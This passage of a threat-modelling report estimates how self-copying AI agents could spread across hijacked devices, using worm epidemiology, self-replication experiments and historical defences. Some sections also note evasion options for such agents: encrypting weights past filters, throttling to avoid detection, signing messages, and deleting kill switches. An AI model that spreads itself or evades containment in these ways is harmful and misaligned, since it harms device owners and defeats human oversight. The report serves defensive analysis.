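Nearly any device that can run the harness and reach the internet is then a capable host. A TV box that needs 14 others to run a mediocre model slowly could run the harness for one of the best models in the world, with the model working at full speed. For this kind of agent, the density of capable hosts is close to the density of vulnerable devices, as it was for Slammer.

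The agent instead needs access to the model, through its own account, a stolen one or that of the hijacked machine's owner. This need for access limits its growth. If two million devices each used 20 tokens per second, they would use 40 million tokens per second in total, as much as 20,000 H100s could generate at the rate in the TV-box estimate. Somebody would have to pay for that, and the provider would almost certainly notice the sudden rise in demand.

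The provider can also cut the agent off everywhere at once, if it can tell the agent's requests from those of ordinary customers. That would be a serious obstacle for an agent that depends on one of the few companies with the strongest models. An agent that can use open-weight models could switch to another host when one closes its account, because many companies offer them. It could also use unprotected model servers or captured GPUs. Open-weight models are some months behind the best, so the agent would lose some ability, but it could keep running after every large provider had blocked it.

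## How would density, patching and device mix together change an AI agent's spread?

A short formula can combine measurements from old worms with those from AI agents. The formula is new and untested against a real outbreak, so it is better for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting.

Suppose an agent deals with one target at a time. It searches for an average time τ before it finds a vulnerable machine. It then spends a hop time T breaking in and starting a copy, and this works with probability q. The growth rate is

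K = q / (T + τ), with τ = 1/(s p),

where s is the number of probes per second and p the vulnerable density. For a classic worm, T is almost zero and q is close to one, which leaves the old formula K = s p.

The Decoder puts a successful hop in Palisade's four-country chain at about 50 minutes, and the model in that test, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 percent of its single runs. With these values and no time lost on searching, the number of copies doubles every 1.75 hours. (The formula assumes that hop times vary randomly. If every hop took exactly 50 minutes, doubling would take two hours.)

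### When density stops setting the speed

Searching takes as long as the hop when p = 1/(sT). On the IPv4 internet, that means about 240,000 vulnerable machines at Code Red's 6 probes per second, or about 360 at Slammer's 4,000. If there are many more machines than the number for its probe rate, the agent spends most of its time breaking in and copying itself, so density has little effect on its speed. If there are many fewer, it spends most of its time searching, and its growth depends on density almost as much as a classic worm's.

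Halving the density of vulnerable machines halves a classic worm's growth rate, but it slows an AI agent less. If one address in 10,000 is vulnerable, an agent that sends 6 probes per second needs 28 minutes to find each target. Halving the density raises that to 56 minutes. With the 50-minute hop added, the total rises from 78 to 106 minutes, so the agent's growth rate falls by only about a quarter. At 4,000 probes per second, the search takes a few seconds at either density, and the agent hardly slows down.

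The table gives doubling times for the populations of three old outbreaks and for a hypothetical 300 machines.

| Vulnerable machines on IPv4 | Classic worm, 6 probes per second | Agent, 6 probes per second | Agent, 4,000 probes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359,000 (Code Red) | 23 minutes | 2.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 75,000 (Slammer) | 1.8 hours | 7.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 12,000 (Witty) | 11 hours | 1.5 days | 1.8 hours |
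| 300 | 19 days | 58 days | 3.8 hours |

An agent could also run an ordinary scanning program to search for targets while the model works on a break-in. Growth would then depend only on the slower task. In the example with one vulnerable machine in 10,000, halving the density would cut the growth rate of an agent making 6 probes per second by a tenth instead of a quarter.

The last row matters because an agent that carries its own model can put full copies only on capable hosts, and the earlier example based on Mirai's density had only about 300 of them. With so few, even a very fast scanner spends more than half of its time searching. The speed of such an agent therefore still depends on density, but on the density of capable hosts rather than of all vulnerable devices.

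### How long copies have to last

If a copy lasts for an average time L before somebody removes it, the reproduction number is

R = q L / (T + τ).

If each hop takes 50 minutes and succeeds 33 percent of the time, and the agent spends no time searching for targets, R is one when copies last about 2.5 hours. The outbreak dies out if defenders remove copies sooner than that on average. For R to reach one, copies would need to last only about an hour at Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81 percent, but 14 hours at a success rate of 6 percent.

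Defenders have much more time against a home-device agent that doubles every three days. The agent dies out if its copies last less than 4.3 days on average. In general, an outbreak shrinks when defenders remove half the existing copies faster than the number of copies would otherwise double.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive an equivalent condition, in which the number of agents grows if the success rate multiplied by the number of new agents per success exceeds the fraction of agents lost during one attempt. If copies last five hours and an attempt takes 50 minutes, a sixth of them disappear per attempt, so an agent that gains one copy per success needs a success rate above 17 percent. Qwen3.6-27B is well above that threshold. The larger Qwen model is just above it on the first hop, at 19 percent, but falls below it on later hops, at 9 and 6 percent.

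Fast removal also makes density matter more. Let R₀ be the reproduction number when searching takes no time. The outbreak then dies out once fewer than

N = 2³² / (s T (R₀ − 1))

vulnerable machines are left. With copies that last five hours, R₀ is 2 and the limit is about 360 machines for an agent with 4,000 probes per second. If copies last ten hours, R₀ is 4 and the limit falls to 120. For an agent with 6 probes per second, the corresponding limits are 240,000 and 80,000. Reducing density can therefore stop a slow scanner, but against a fast one defenders would have to fix nearly every machine or remove copies within hours.

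Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. If copies of the 50-minute agent lasted that long, each would make about 95 more while targets were plentiful. However, staff would probably notice such a conspicuous agent sooner.

### Why patching protects less against a slow-hopping agent

Patching slows a random scanner because fewer of its probes succeed, but an agent limited by its hop time keeps doubling at the same pace until hardly any targets are left. The next table compares the two in the earlier patching example, with a million vulnerable devices, a patch half-life of 30 days and no cleaning.

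| Doubling time at the start | Devices infected by a random scanner | Devices infected by a slow-hopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 559,000 | 661,000 |
| 3 days | 18,000 | 311,000 |
| 5 days | 400 | 159,000 |

The scanner that doubles every five days fails because patching soon lengthens its doubling time. The agent starts with the same doubling time, but patching doesn't slow it in this way. After about three months, the agent's copies outnumber the remaining unpatched devices, and it takes over those as well.

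Patching for 60 days before the release would still cut the number of devices infected by the agent that doubles every three days from about 311,000 to about 88,000. But if the agent learned to exploit new holes as fast as owners closed the old ones, patching would only stop the pool of vulnerable devices from growing.

### Why capable hosts decide whether an outbreak grows

Most networks contain many thin devices and few capable hosts. Let h be the share of vulnerable machines that are capable, and m the number of attacks that the model on one capable host can direct at once. If breaking in takes equally long on both kinds of machine, capable hosts multiply at the rate

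K = m h q / (T + τ) − c,

where c is the removal rate.

In the Toronto experiment, one GPU could support roughly 6 to 12 copies. In a network with 170 vulnerable devices, ten of which can run the model, h is about 0.06 and m h is between 0.35 and 0.7. The agent then grows somewhat more slowly than it would if every device could run the model and attacked one target at a time. If only one vulnerable device in 1,000 can run the model, m h is about 0.01 and growth is a hundred times slower than in that case, so the doubling time rises from 1.75 hours to about a week.

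An agent can avoid most of that delay if it can tell from outside which machines have strong chips. Some are easy to recognise because they run a model that anyone can connect to. Others show a login page that gives no clue to the hardware.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models how unsafe behaviour spreads between agents of different kinds. It uses a next-generation matrix, a table that shows how many new infections of every kind one infected agent of a given kind causes. The same method works for devices. Suppose each infected capable host takes over 0.5 further capable hosts and 500 cameras, and a camera cannot attack anything without a model to direct it. The reproduction number is then 0.5, and the outbreak dies out despite the 500 cameras per host because the hosts that direct them disappear faster than they are replaced.

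Cameras change this result if they lead the agent to capable hosts it could not otherwise reach. A hijacked camera inside a home might give the agent access to a gaming computer that the router hides from the internet. If cameras raised the number of capable hosts within reach from 300 to 3,000, the doubling time at 4,000 probes per second would fall from 3.8 hours to 2.

Removal also limits how much thinking the agent can do at once, because it leaves fewer capable hosts infected. With 300 capable hosts and an R of 4, a lasting infection would hold about 225 at a time, provided cleaned machines stayed vulnerable. At 6 to 12 copies of the agent per host, those 225 hosts could direct between 1,350 and 2,700 attacks at once.

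Variety in software affects q and T. If the agent has to work out a new attack for every machine, each hop takes the full time. But the copies in Guan and colleagues' worm broadcast the passwords they found and reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine. If the agent's copies shared working attacks in the same way, they would need only ten slow break-ins in a network with ten kinds of machine, and most later hops could be nearly as fast as in a uniform network. Variety would slow such an agent for long only if almost every machine needed a different attack.

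### Three scenarios

The values in the next table are partly measured and partly assumed. The doubling times leave out removal.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Doubling time | Ceiling | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | 300 reachable capable hosts, 50-minute hops, 33% success, 4,000 probes per second | about 4 hours | 300 hosts, directing 1,800 to 3,600 attacks at once | number of capable hosts the agent can find |
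| Office network | results of the Toronto experiment | about 1.2 days | the network's vulnerable machines, with reasoning limited by its GPUs | how soon staff disconnect infected machines |
| Home devices | three-day doubling, two million vulnerable TV boxes | 3 days | computing power of about 40 H100s | how long copies survive on a device |

In the data-centre scenario, the agent takes over 90 percent of the hosts in about 38 hours. This result depends more on whether the real number of hosts is closer to 30 or 30,000 than on any likely error in the hop time. With 30 hosts, the doubling time is almost a day and the agent soon runs out of targets, while with 30,000 the doubling time is 1.8 hours. If each of 300 hosts had one H100, the agent would have more than seven times the computing power of the whole TV-box botnet.

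The office figure comes from the Toronto worm, which took five days to spread from a single machine to half of 33, or about four doublings. At that pace, staff would have to disconnect machines less than 1.8 days after infection, on average. People could respond in that time, but only if somebody noticed the intrusion early. A company with no GPUs could still host thin copies that depend on a model elsewhere. Blocking their connection to that model would stop them all from reasoning.

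The three-day doubling time for home devices is an assumption, but it fits the doubling every few days that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports from Zhou and Freeman's study. Getting a model running on a new target takes an estimated 28 to 51 hours, and the measured success rates are 45 to 84 percent, which together imply a doubling time between one day and just over three. Breaking in and waiting for devices to come back online would add to that time. So would splitting a model across several devices, because the agent would need to capture all of them to gain one more copy.

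At three days per doubling, the agent needs about two months to infect a million boxes. That may not be enough time to stop it, because few owners would notice an infection and many of these devices will never receive a patch. The infected boxes could also be almost anywhere. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) reports a single botnet with devices in more than 200 countries.

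Restarts may be the larger obstacle. An agent that needs a day or more to install itself would die out if its copies disappeared as fast as Hajime's did. It would have to store itself on the device so that it could run again after a restart, as some botnet malware already does.

### How far the numbers could be off

The 33 percent success rate is probably too high for real networks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that real web applications, unlike those in the test, rarely leave the machine's own login details where an intruder can find them. An agent would usually need extra steps to get from the application to the operating system. If the rate were a tenth as high, the doubling time without searching would be 17.5 hours instead of 1.75, and copies would have to last more than a day for the outbreak to grow.

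Palisade also counted a copy as a success if it answered questions, but in the formula a copy counts only if it goes on to attack. In a stricter version of the test, the agent that installed the copy also had to launch its next attack without help from the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. There were too few runs to give a reliable rate, but the results suggest that 33 percent is optimistic for current open-weight models.

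Better models would make the agent spread faster. When searching takes no time, the doubling time is proportional to the hop time divided by the success rate (T/q), so halving the hop time and doubling the success rate would make the number of copies grow four times as fast. If the agent carries its own weights, each hop takes at least as long as transferring them, which is about 16 minutes over a fast connection for the larger Qwen model. With instant break-ins and an 81 percent success rate, the number of copies would double about every 14 minutes, somewhat faster than Code Red.

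Shorter hops also make density matter more. At 4,000 probes per second, finding a target takes as long as a 16-minute hop when about 1,100 machines are vulnerable, and as long as a 50-minute hop when about 360 are. If an agent that copies only a few text files, like those in *Personality self-replicators*, needed five minutes per hop, the figure would be 3,600 machines at the same scanning speed and 2.4 million at Code Red's. A drop in the number of vulnerable devices would therefore slow these agents much more than Palisade's.

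Home connections could make each hop take far longer. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, sending 119 gigabytes takes 13 hours, so at a 33 percent success rate the doubling time would be more than a day. Sending a compressed 9-billion-parameter model of about 6 gigabytes takes 40 minutes. Slow connections may also lower the success rate, because transfer timeouts were a common reason Palisade's agents failed after breaking in. Downloading the weights from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did, would avoid the slow upload, but the website's operator could block the download.

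The formula also treats each attempt as independent. Suppose the agent's attempts succeed two times out of three on half of the vulnerable machines and never succeed on the other half. The average success rate is still 33 percent, so the outbreak starts just as fast, but it can reach only half as many machines. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* warns that common model versions and shared prompts can make failures cluster. Copies of one model are likely to fail on the same machines, so trying again with more copies might not help.

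### Copies that help one another

Success could also rise as copies accumulate, if they divide up the work and share what they learn. Crawley and Tanaka model this possibility. In their model, the chance that a joint attempt succeeds is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(N/N₁)^(−β),

where N is now the number of agents, p₁ the success rate measured with N₁ agents, and β describes how much collaboration helps. A small group can then die out while a large group of identical agents grows. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect.

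In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time but need a 20 percent success rate to replace their losses. With β at 0.035, the population grows once it exceeds about 463 agents. Doubling β would lower that threshold to 86 agents, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for breaking into machines and starting copies there. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams on cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16 agents.

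Their model also assumes that one joint success adds new agents in proportion to the size of the group. That fits a group that discovers an exploit every member can use better than one where each break-in yields a single machine, as in Palisade's experiment. They acknowledge that the model also leaves out any shortage of targets. If the network had only 300 capable hosts, each able to run one agent, a population with a threshold of 463 could never take off by itself.

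The threshold is still a reason to be cautious about tests with a few agents. An outbreak that fails to grow from one machine might grow if somebody released a thousand copies together, and nobody could tell this from a single agent's success rate. In the basic hop model, by contrast, a larger release mainly saves time.

### Outbreaks among agents that are already running

Other published models describe malicious text spreading between AI agents. This text can spread without transferring weights or finding capable hosts, so the models' numbers don't apply to hijacked machines, but the mathematics is similar.

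*AgentWorm* (2026) combines measured attack success rates of 40 to 84 percent with an epidemic model in which cleaned agents become vulnerable again. Even if operators clean half of the infected agents in each cycle of interactions, between 37 and 58 percent stay infected in the long run. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each infected agent exposes five others per cycle. If each exposes only one, the outbreak dies out under the same equations for every AI model tested. How often agents come into contact therefore matters at least as much as how easily each one can be compromised, just as spread between devices depends on the number of targets found as well as the chance of breaking into each.

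*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the spread of malicious text through files that agents shared. Of 318 infected agents in 12 runs, 53 percent infected nobody, and the most active fifth caused 69 percent of the infections. Chance could explain much of that imbalance. Over a whole outbreak, each infected agent infects slightly less than one other on average. If infections happened at random and at a constant rate, about half of the agents would infect nobody and the top fifth would cause about 65 percent of the infections. But the three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents, far more than chance would normally produce. Agents infected early have more agents left to infect.

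The total number of infections in that study rose roughly in a straight line, as it did with the Toronto worm. The study attributes this to the shrinking pool of clean agents. A network of 33 machines allows only about five doublings before it is full, so an agent that could spread exponentially on the internet might never do so in a laboratory of that size.

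## What has stopped outbreaks already under way?

Patching during an outbreak is too slow to stop a fast worm, so defenders have also tried to block the worm's traffic, cut it off from its operators or delete its copies. They developed these measures against programs that always behaved the same way. An AI agent can change its attack and needs no operator, but it spreads more slowly than most of those programs did and uses far more of a machine's resources.

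### Blocking a worm's traffic

During the Code Red outbreak of July 2001, network operators improvised defenses. Some blocked all incoming requests to their web servers, some blocked only requests that contained the worm's code, and others stopped infected machines from sending requests out. Moore, Shannon and colleagues report in *Internet Quarantine* that these measures gave parts of the internet limited protection but did not halt the worm. They then simulated how well blocking would work if operators did it faster and more widely.

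Their simulated worm had 360,000 vulnerable machines to infect, and each infected machine sent ten probes per second. A worm that happens to find a few victims early spreads much faster than average, so they ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged a defence by the infection level that 95 percent of runs stayed below. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 percent of the machines on average, but 80 percent by this stricter measure.

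One defence was address blocking, in which everyone refuses traffic from any machine known to have the worm. It kept infections below 1 percent only if everyone blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. This limit follows from the growth formula. A copy of this worm takes 20 minutes on average to find a victim, so if defenders block copies sooner, each infects fewer than one other machine and the outbreak dies out.

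The other defence, content filtering, drops any traffic that contains the worm's code. One description of the code works against every copy, so filtering could begin as late as two hours after the first infection. Against a worm ten times as fast, holding infections to 10 percent meant starting address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. Against a worm that sent 1,000 probes per second, and so grew about as fast in this population as Slammer did, filtering had to begin within two minutes.

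These times assume that the whole internet takes part. To test partial coverage, Moore and colleagues placed Code Red's victims on a map of the internet's networks in 2001. When three quarters of customer networks filtered the worm at their borders, starting after two hours, it still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected networks kept infections below 5 percent, because most traffic between other networks passes through them.

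Even with that kind of filter, a faster worm sending 100 probes per second infected at least 18 percent of the machines, however quickly the 100 best-connected networks reacted. The paper attributes this to the 0.3 percent of paths between networks that the filters did not cover. The share was higher for paths between individual vulnerable machines, where 1.1 percent stayed open. Even filtering by every network left 0.7 percent open, presumably because those paths connect machines inside the same network.

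The simulations use real data on victims and networks, so they are good evidence of what blocking would have required. They don't show that anyone could have met those requirements. In the real outbreak, administrators could not routinely respond within 24 hours.

Blocking worked against Slammer's traffic, but too late to protect many machines. The worm always used the same port, which few organisations needed for contact with outsiders, so operators could relieve the jammed networks by blocking that port, and they did so without disrupting much else. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it would have cut people off from the web.

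### Would filters recognise an AI agent?

Content filtering depends on the worm's code staying the same. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm changed its form for every victim, the filter would need a new description each time and would work no better than address blocking. An agent that writes a new attack for each target comes close to being such a worm. The file of model weights may be identical on every machine, but the agent can encrypt it before sending. A provider would then see the transfer's size and destination but not its contents.

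The remaining option is address blocking, and defenders have more time to do it against an AI agent because the agent spreads slowly. An agent with 50-minute hops and a 33 percent success rate produces one new copy every two and a half hours while targets are plentiful, compared with one every 20 minutes for the simulated worm. Defenders could therefore stop the agent by blocking each infected machine within two hours, at least if everyone took part.

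Gaps in coverage would matter more, however, because an agent that spends most of its time breaking in loses little speed when it has fewer targets. If as many machines were vulnerable as in the Code Red outbreak and 1.1 percent of paths stayed open, an agent sending 4,000 probes per second would still find a reachable target in less than five minutes. Many of the open paths probably lead to neighbouring machines, so the agent would run out of targets there, but it could take over much of an organisation's network first.

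Organisations can reduce this danger with barriers inside their networks. Guan and colleagues recommend isolating parts of a network from one another and making wider use of "zero trust", which means that a machine has to prove its identity for each connection even if it is already inside the network. Their test network had no internal barriers, so the experiment doesn't show how much these measures would have slowed the worm.

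### Slowing the search

Some defences only slow a worm down. One limits how many new addresses a machine can contact per second, which hardly affects ordinary users. Moore and colleagues report that if every machine had such a limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, but its growth would still be exponential.

The same limit could do much more against an AI agent that looks for rare machines. At Code Red's density, an agent restricted to one new address per second would need over three hours to find each target, and its doubling time would rise from 1.8 hours to almost nine. If only 300 capable hosts existed on the IPv4 internet, each search would take about 166 days. But an agent that controls a machine can switch off any limit set on it, so the router or internet provider would have to enforce the limit. The limit would also do little against an agent that already had a list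 of targets.

Decoys could also become more useful against AI agents than they were against worms. A program called LaBrea, released in 2001, answered probes to unused addresses and kept the connection open so that the worm's search got stuck. A worm could avoid this by not waiting for replies. An AI agent has to study the replies to plan its attack, so a convincing decoy could waste most of the time it needs for a hop. With one decoy for every real target, agents that couldn't tell them apart would double in number every 3.5 hours instead of every 1.75. The decoy could also report the attacking machine, which would speed up address blocking. None of the three AI experiments of 2026 tested decoys.

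### WannaCry's accidental switch

Each copy of the WannaCry worm began by trying to contact the same unregistered web address, and stopped if it got an answer. On 12 May 2017, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it to study the worm, without knowing that this would stop new copies from spreading. By then the outbreak had lasted about seven hours.

Registering WannaCry's kill-switch domain was probably the most effective single action against a large worm, and it cost about ten dollars. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion of damage, compared with about $1 billion for the real WannaCry. Those versions include other changes to the worms, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the kill switch alone. Nobody can know how many more machines WannaCry would have reached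 that weekend without the kill switch.

The switch did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted, and copies that couldn't reach the internet never received the answer that would have stopped them. Other people soon released versions with a different address or no working switch. In August 2018, one variant shut down factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

The designers of an AI agent can build in a kill switch on purpose. Guan and colleagues built features into their prototype to contain its spread, and ran it in a sealed network. A criminal has less reason to include a switch and could remove one from copied code. An agent that can edit its own harness could also delete the switch, either deliberately or while repairing something else.

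### Cutting botnets off from their operators

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Each copy calculated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for new instructions, so its operators needed to register only one to send instructions. Researchers worked out the calculation and began registering the addresses first. When a later version increased the list to 50,000 addresses a day, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to block or register them worldwide.

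Defenders largely cut Conficker's operators off from the infected machines, although a later version of the worm could pass updates directly from one copy to another. But this did not remove the worm from those machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years later, after its operators had abandoned it. People removed the worm even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP.

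Botnets without a central server are harder to shut down. In Sality, which dated from 2003, infected computers passed commands directly to one another. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes Sality's long survival to this design. The security company CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries disrupted it in August 2026.

*Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes how CrowdStrike and authorities disrupted the Sality botnet. Every infected computer kept a list of well-connected members of the botnet, called super peers, through which it received information. CrowdStrike inserted false entries into these lists until the computers lost contact with the rest of the botnet and could no longer receive commands or new malware. Authorities also seized web addresses that the computers could otherwise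 have used for downloads.

The operation shows that defenders can break up a network that has no central server. But the work was unusually complex. The botnet had just over 15,000 computers, and all of them still had the malware afterwards. The operator is still free, and Martin notes that a new botnet could follow.

Isolating a rogue AI's copies in the same way would stop only its thin devices, which don't hold the full agent. Sality's isolated copies became fairly harmless because they depended on commands from a person, but a full copy of an AI agent has its own model and instructions, so it could keep attacking alone.

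Defenders might still be able to interfere with the messages that copies exchange. Copies of the Toronto worm, for example, shared passwords and target reservations. False passwords would waste the copies' time, and false reservations could steer them away from machines that no copy had attacked yet. An agent could counter this by having its copies sign their messages cryptographically. Nobody has tested such interference on a spreading agent.

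Authorities also target services that botnets depend on. In July 2026 the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network linked to the Popa botnet of television boxes (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). The next month, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of web addresses for QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms that it says Chinese state-sponsored hackers used. Such actions can deprive an AI agent of a route into homes or a way to hide its traffic, but they don't stop copies that are already running.

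### Deleting malware from other people's machines

Police sometimes remove malware remotely. Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly through email attachments, infected over 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to US officials. That January, authorities from eight countries took over its servers and used them to send infected computers a replacement program, which uninstalled Emotet on 25 April.

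In November, another botnet called Trickbot began installing a new version of Emotet. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. That is only 8 percent of the earlier figure, and the two counts cover different periods, but Emotet's return shows that a botnet's operators can rebuild it after a successful clean-up.

In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained access to a server that controlled the program, which had a built-in command for deleting itself. The FBI obtained nine warrants for the work, the first in August 2024. The operation reached only a small part of the outbreak, since Sekoia had seen at least 90,000 internet addresses around the world contact that server each day.

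Other recent operations have had mixed or unknown results. In November 2026, US authorities removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized web addresses linked to it (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). It is too early to tell whether Gootloader will return. The action against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets in March 2026 did not eliminate Kimwolf, and a newer version was still active in August.

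The Emotet and PlugX clean-ups worked because the malware accepted commands from a server that defenders had captured. A rogue AI has no such server. To delete its copies, defenders would have to break into each machine or find a weakness that would let them give the agent instructions. They would also need legal authority in every country with infected machines, and the PlugX warrants alone took months.

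A single clean-up also delays an agent only briefly if the machines stay vulnerable. If defenders delete 99 percent of its copies while it still has plenty of targets, the agent needs between six and seven doublings to recover. That takes about 20 days if it doubles every three days, and less than 12 hours if it doubles every 1.75 hours. The Toronto researchers saw this on a small scale when the one copy they had overlooked spread through their network again. Defenders therefore have to keep removing copies or use the delay to fix the vulnerabilities.

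### Sending a worm after a worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week after it appeared, somebody released another worm, Welchia, that used the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and then searched for other computers to clean and patch. It was designed to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia's search traffic overloaded networks that Blaster had not affected. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' shared network and Air Canada's check-in desks, and it interrupted people by restarting their computers. It did patch some computers, but the harm is much better documented than the benefit.

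A counter-worm also starts late. Suppose it spreads as fast as the original but can't take over machines the original already holds. If the original has 10,000 copies when somebody releases 100 copies of the counter-worm, the counter-worm will reach only about 1 percent of the remaining machines. Welchia had an advantage because it could enter computers that already had Blaster. Many newer kinds of malware close the security hole they used to get in, so a counter-worm can't enter the same way.

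AI could make this idea tempting again, because an agent that can find and exploit a weakness might also be able to repair it. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch vulnerabilities. That would be reasonable on a network whose owner has agreed to it and can limit which machines the agent reaches. Releasing it on the internet would repeat the mistakes made with Welchia, using a program whose behaviour is harder to predict. Defenders would also have trouble telling its copies from those of the agent it was meant to stop.

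### Internet providers and their customers

Most owners of hijacked household devices don't know about the infection, but their internet provider could find out. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the provider acts. The study followed 220 customers of a medium-sized Dutch provider who had Mirai infections. The researchers randomly assigned them to quarantine, an email or no notice. Quarantined customers could reach little except a page that told them about the infection and how to remove it.

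Within 14 days, 92 percent of the quarantined customers were free of Mirai. The emails had no observable effect compared with sending nothing. But 58 to 74 percent of infections also disappeared in the control group and two comparison networks, where customers received no notice. Quarantine therefore added at least 18 percentage points, a large improvement.

Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence for any measure against an outbreak under way, although it comes from one provider and a small number of customers. Only 5 percent of the customers who had got rid of Mirai were reinfected in the next five months, while vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory were reinfected within minutes. The researchers considered several explanations for the difference and found none satisfactory. Interviews showed that many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software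 on their computers, which can't remove Mirai from a camera.

Customers who were not notified would probably not recover at such a high rate from an AI agent that could survive the restarts that remove Mirai. Even if owners removed the agent as fast as those customers lost Mirai, its copies would last 10 to 16 days on average. An agent that doubles every three days dies out only if its copies last less than 4.3 days on average.

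Even cleaning devices at the quarantine group's rate, an average of about five and a half days, would be slightly too slow. But a quarantined device can't attack anyone on the internet, even before its owner cleans it. The spread therefore depends on how soon the provider isolates the household. A provider that did so within a day or two would stop most copies from replacing themselves, even if owners took weeks to clean their devices.

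Voluntary help seems to achieve much less. Several countries set up national centres to help people clean infected computers. Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly Conficker disappeared in countries with and without a centre, and found no visible effect. Factors such as a country's level of technical development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because countries differ in many ways. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because its operators could no longer use it. Still, the result fits the failure of the Dutch emails, since in both cases people could do nothing if they chose.

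Quarantine costs the provider money and annoys its customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Çetin and colleagues therefore doubt that many providers will adopt it without better incentives. Providers that control the vulnerable equipment can avoid some of that cost by patching it remotely, as several did in late 2016 to protect their customers' routers against Mirai.

### Finding an AI agent by its traffic

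Somebody has to notice an infection before the machine can be isolated. Machines infected with Code Red or Mirai could be detected because they probed random addresses, which is how the Dutch study found Mirai's victims. An AI agent that picked its targets carefully would send far fewer probes, but it would leave other traces.

Nobody knows how much these measures would help, because no published study has tested a self-copying agent against a working security team. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert on hacking techniques, thinks Palisade's results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

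Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, says that large file transfers and constant communication between devices could make an infection easier to detect. For a small model, the direction of the transfer may be a better sign than its size, because homes often download several gigabytes but upload that much less often. A television box that sends 6 gigabytes to a stranger's home is therefore unusual. But the internet provider sees only the household's total traffic, which may also include video calls and photo backups.

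If a model were split across 15 boxes and each box passed on 3,000 two-byte numbers for every token, then at 0.39 tokens per second each box would send about 200 megabytes a day. That amount wouldn't attract attention, but traffic that continues day and night between the same few homes might. Defenders who traced one box could then find the others in its group.

Heavy processor use is the other obvious sign, as it was with the Morris worm. A company that tracks its GPU use should notice a sudden rise, but the owner of a television box will probably just restart it or blame the manufacturer. An agent could limit itself to half of a machine's processing power, or work only at night. This would make it harder to notice, but each hop would take about twice as long, which would give defenders more time to find it in other ways.

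### Where an AI agent still depends on others

A company can cut off an agent that depends on its hosted model, but Guan and colleagues point out that such central controls don't affect a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines. Defenders would then have to find the machines that run the model for the others.

Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its weights from a public hub instead of carrying them. The hub's operator would see the same file going to an unusual number of home connections. It could block the downloads and give internet providers the addresses of those connections, much as researchers do when they take over a botnet's control address. But ordinary users download the same models, so the operator would need some other sign to tell them apart from infected machines. Once a few infected machines had the weights, they could also supply them to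 the others.

A self-contained agent on scattered home devices has none of these points of control. Defenders would have to rely on thousands of internet providers, some of which would not take part. Suppose the agent doubles every three days, and providers that serve 80 percent of the vulnerable homes isolate each infection after one day on average, while the others do nothing. The outbreak would keep growing through the remaining homes, but it would double only about every 12 days. Starting from a single device, the agent would need about eight months instead of two to make a million copies.

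## What has reduced the number of vulnerable devices beforehand?

Once an outbreak has started, defenders have to find each infected machine before it infects others. Protecting machines in advance avoids that race, and it can stop an outbreak even if many machines stay unprotected.

### How much coverage is enough

Suppose manufacturers and owners protect a share v of the vulnerable machines, chosen at random. A worm that guesses addresses then finds victims only 1 − v times as often, so its reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − v). This is below one when

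v > 1 − 1/R.

Vaccination works the same way. If each infected machine would otherwise infect four others, protecting 75 percent of the vulnerable machines is enough to keep an outbreak from growing. The other 25 percent are as easy to break into as before, but hardly any infected machines are left to attack them. The table shows this for a million vulnerable machines, assuming cleaned machines stay immune.

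| Machines protected beforehand | Reproduction number | Machines eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 980,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 400,000 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 94,000 |
| 80% | 0.8 | about 5 for each starting machine |

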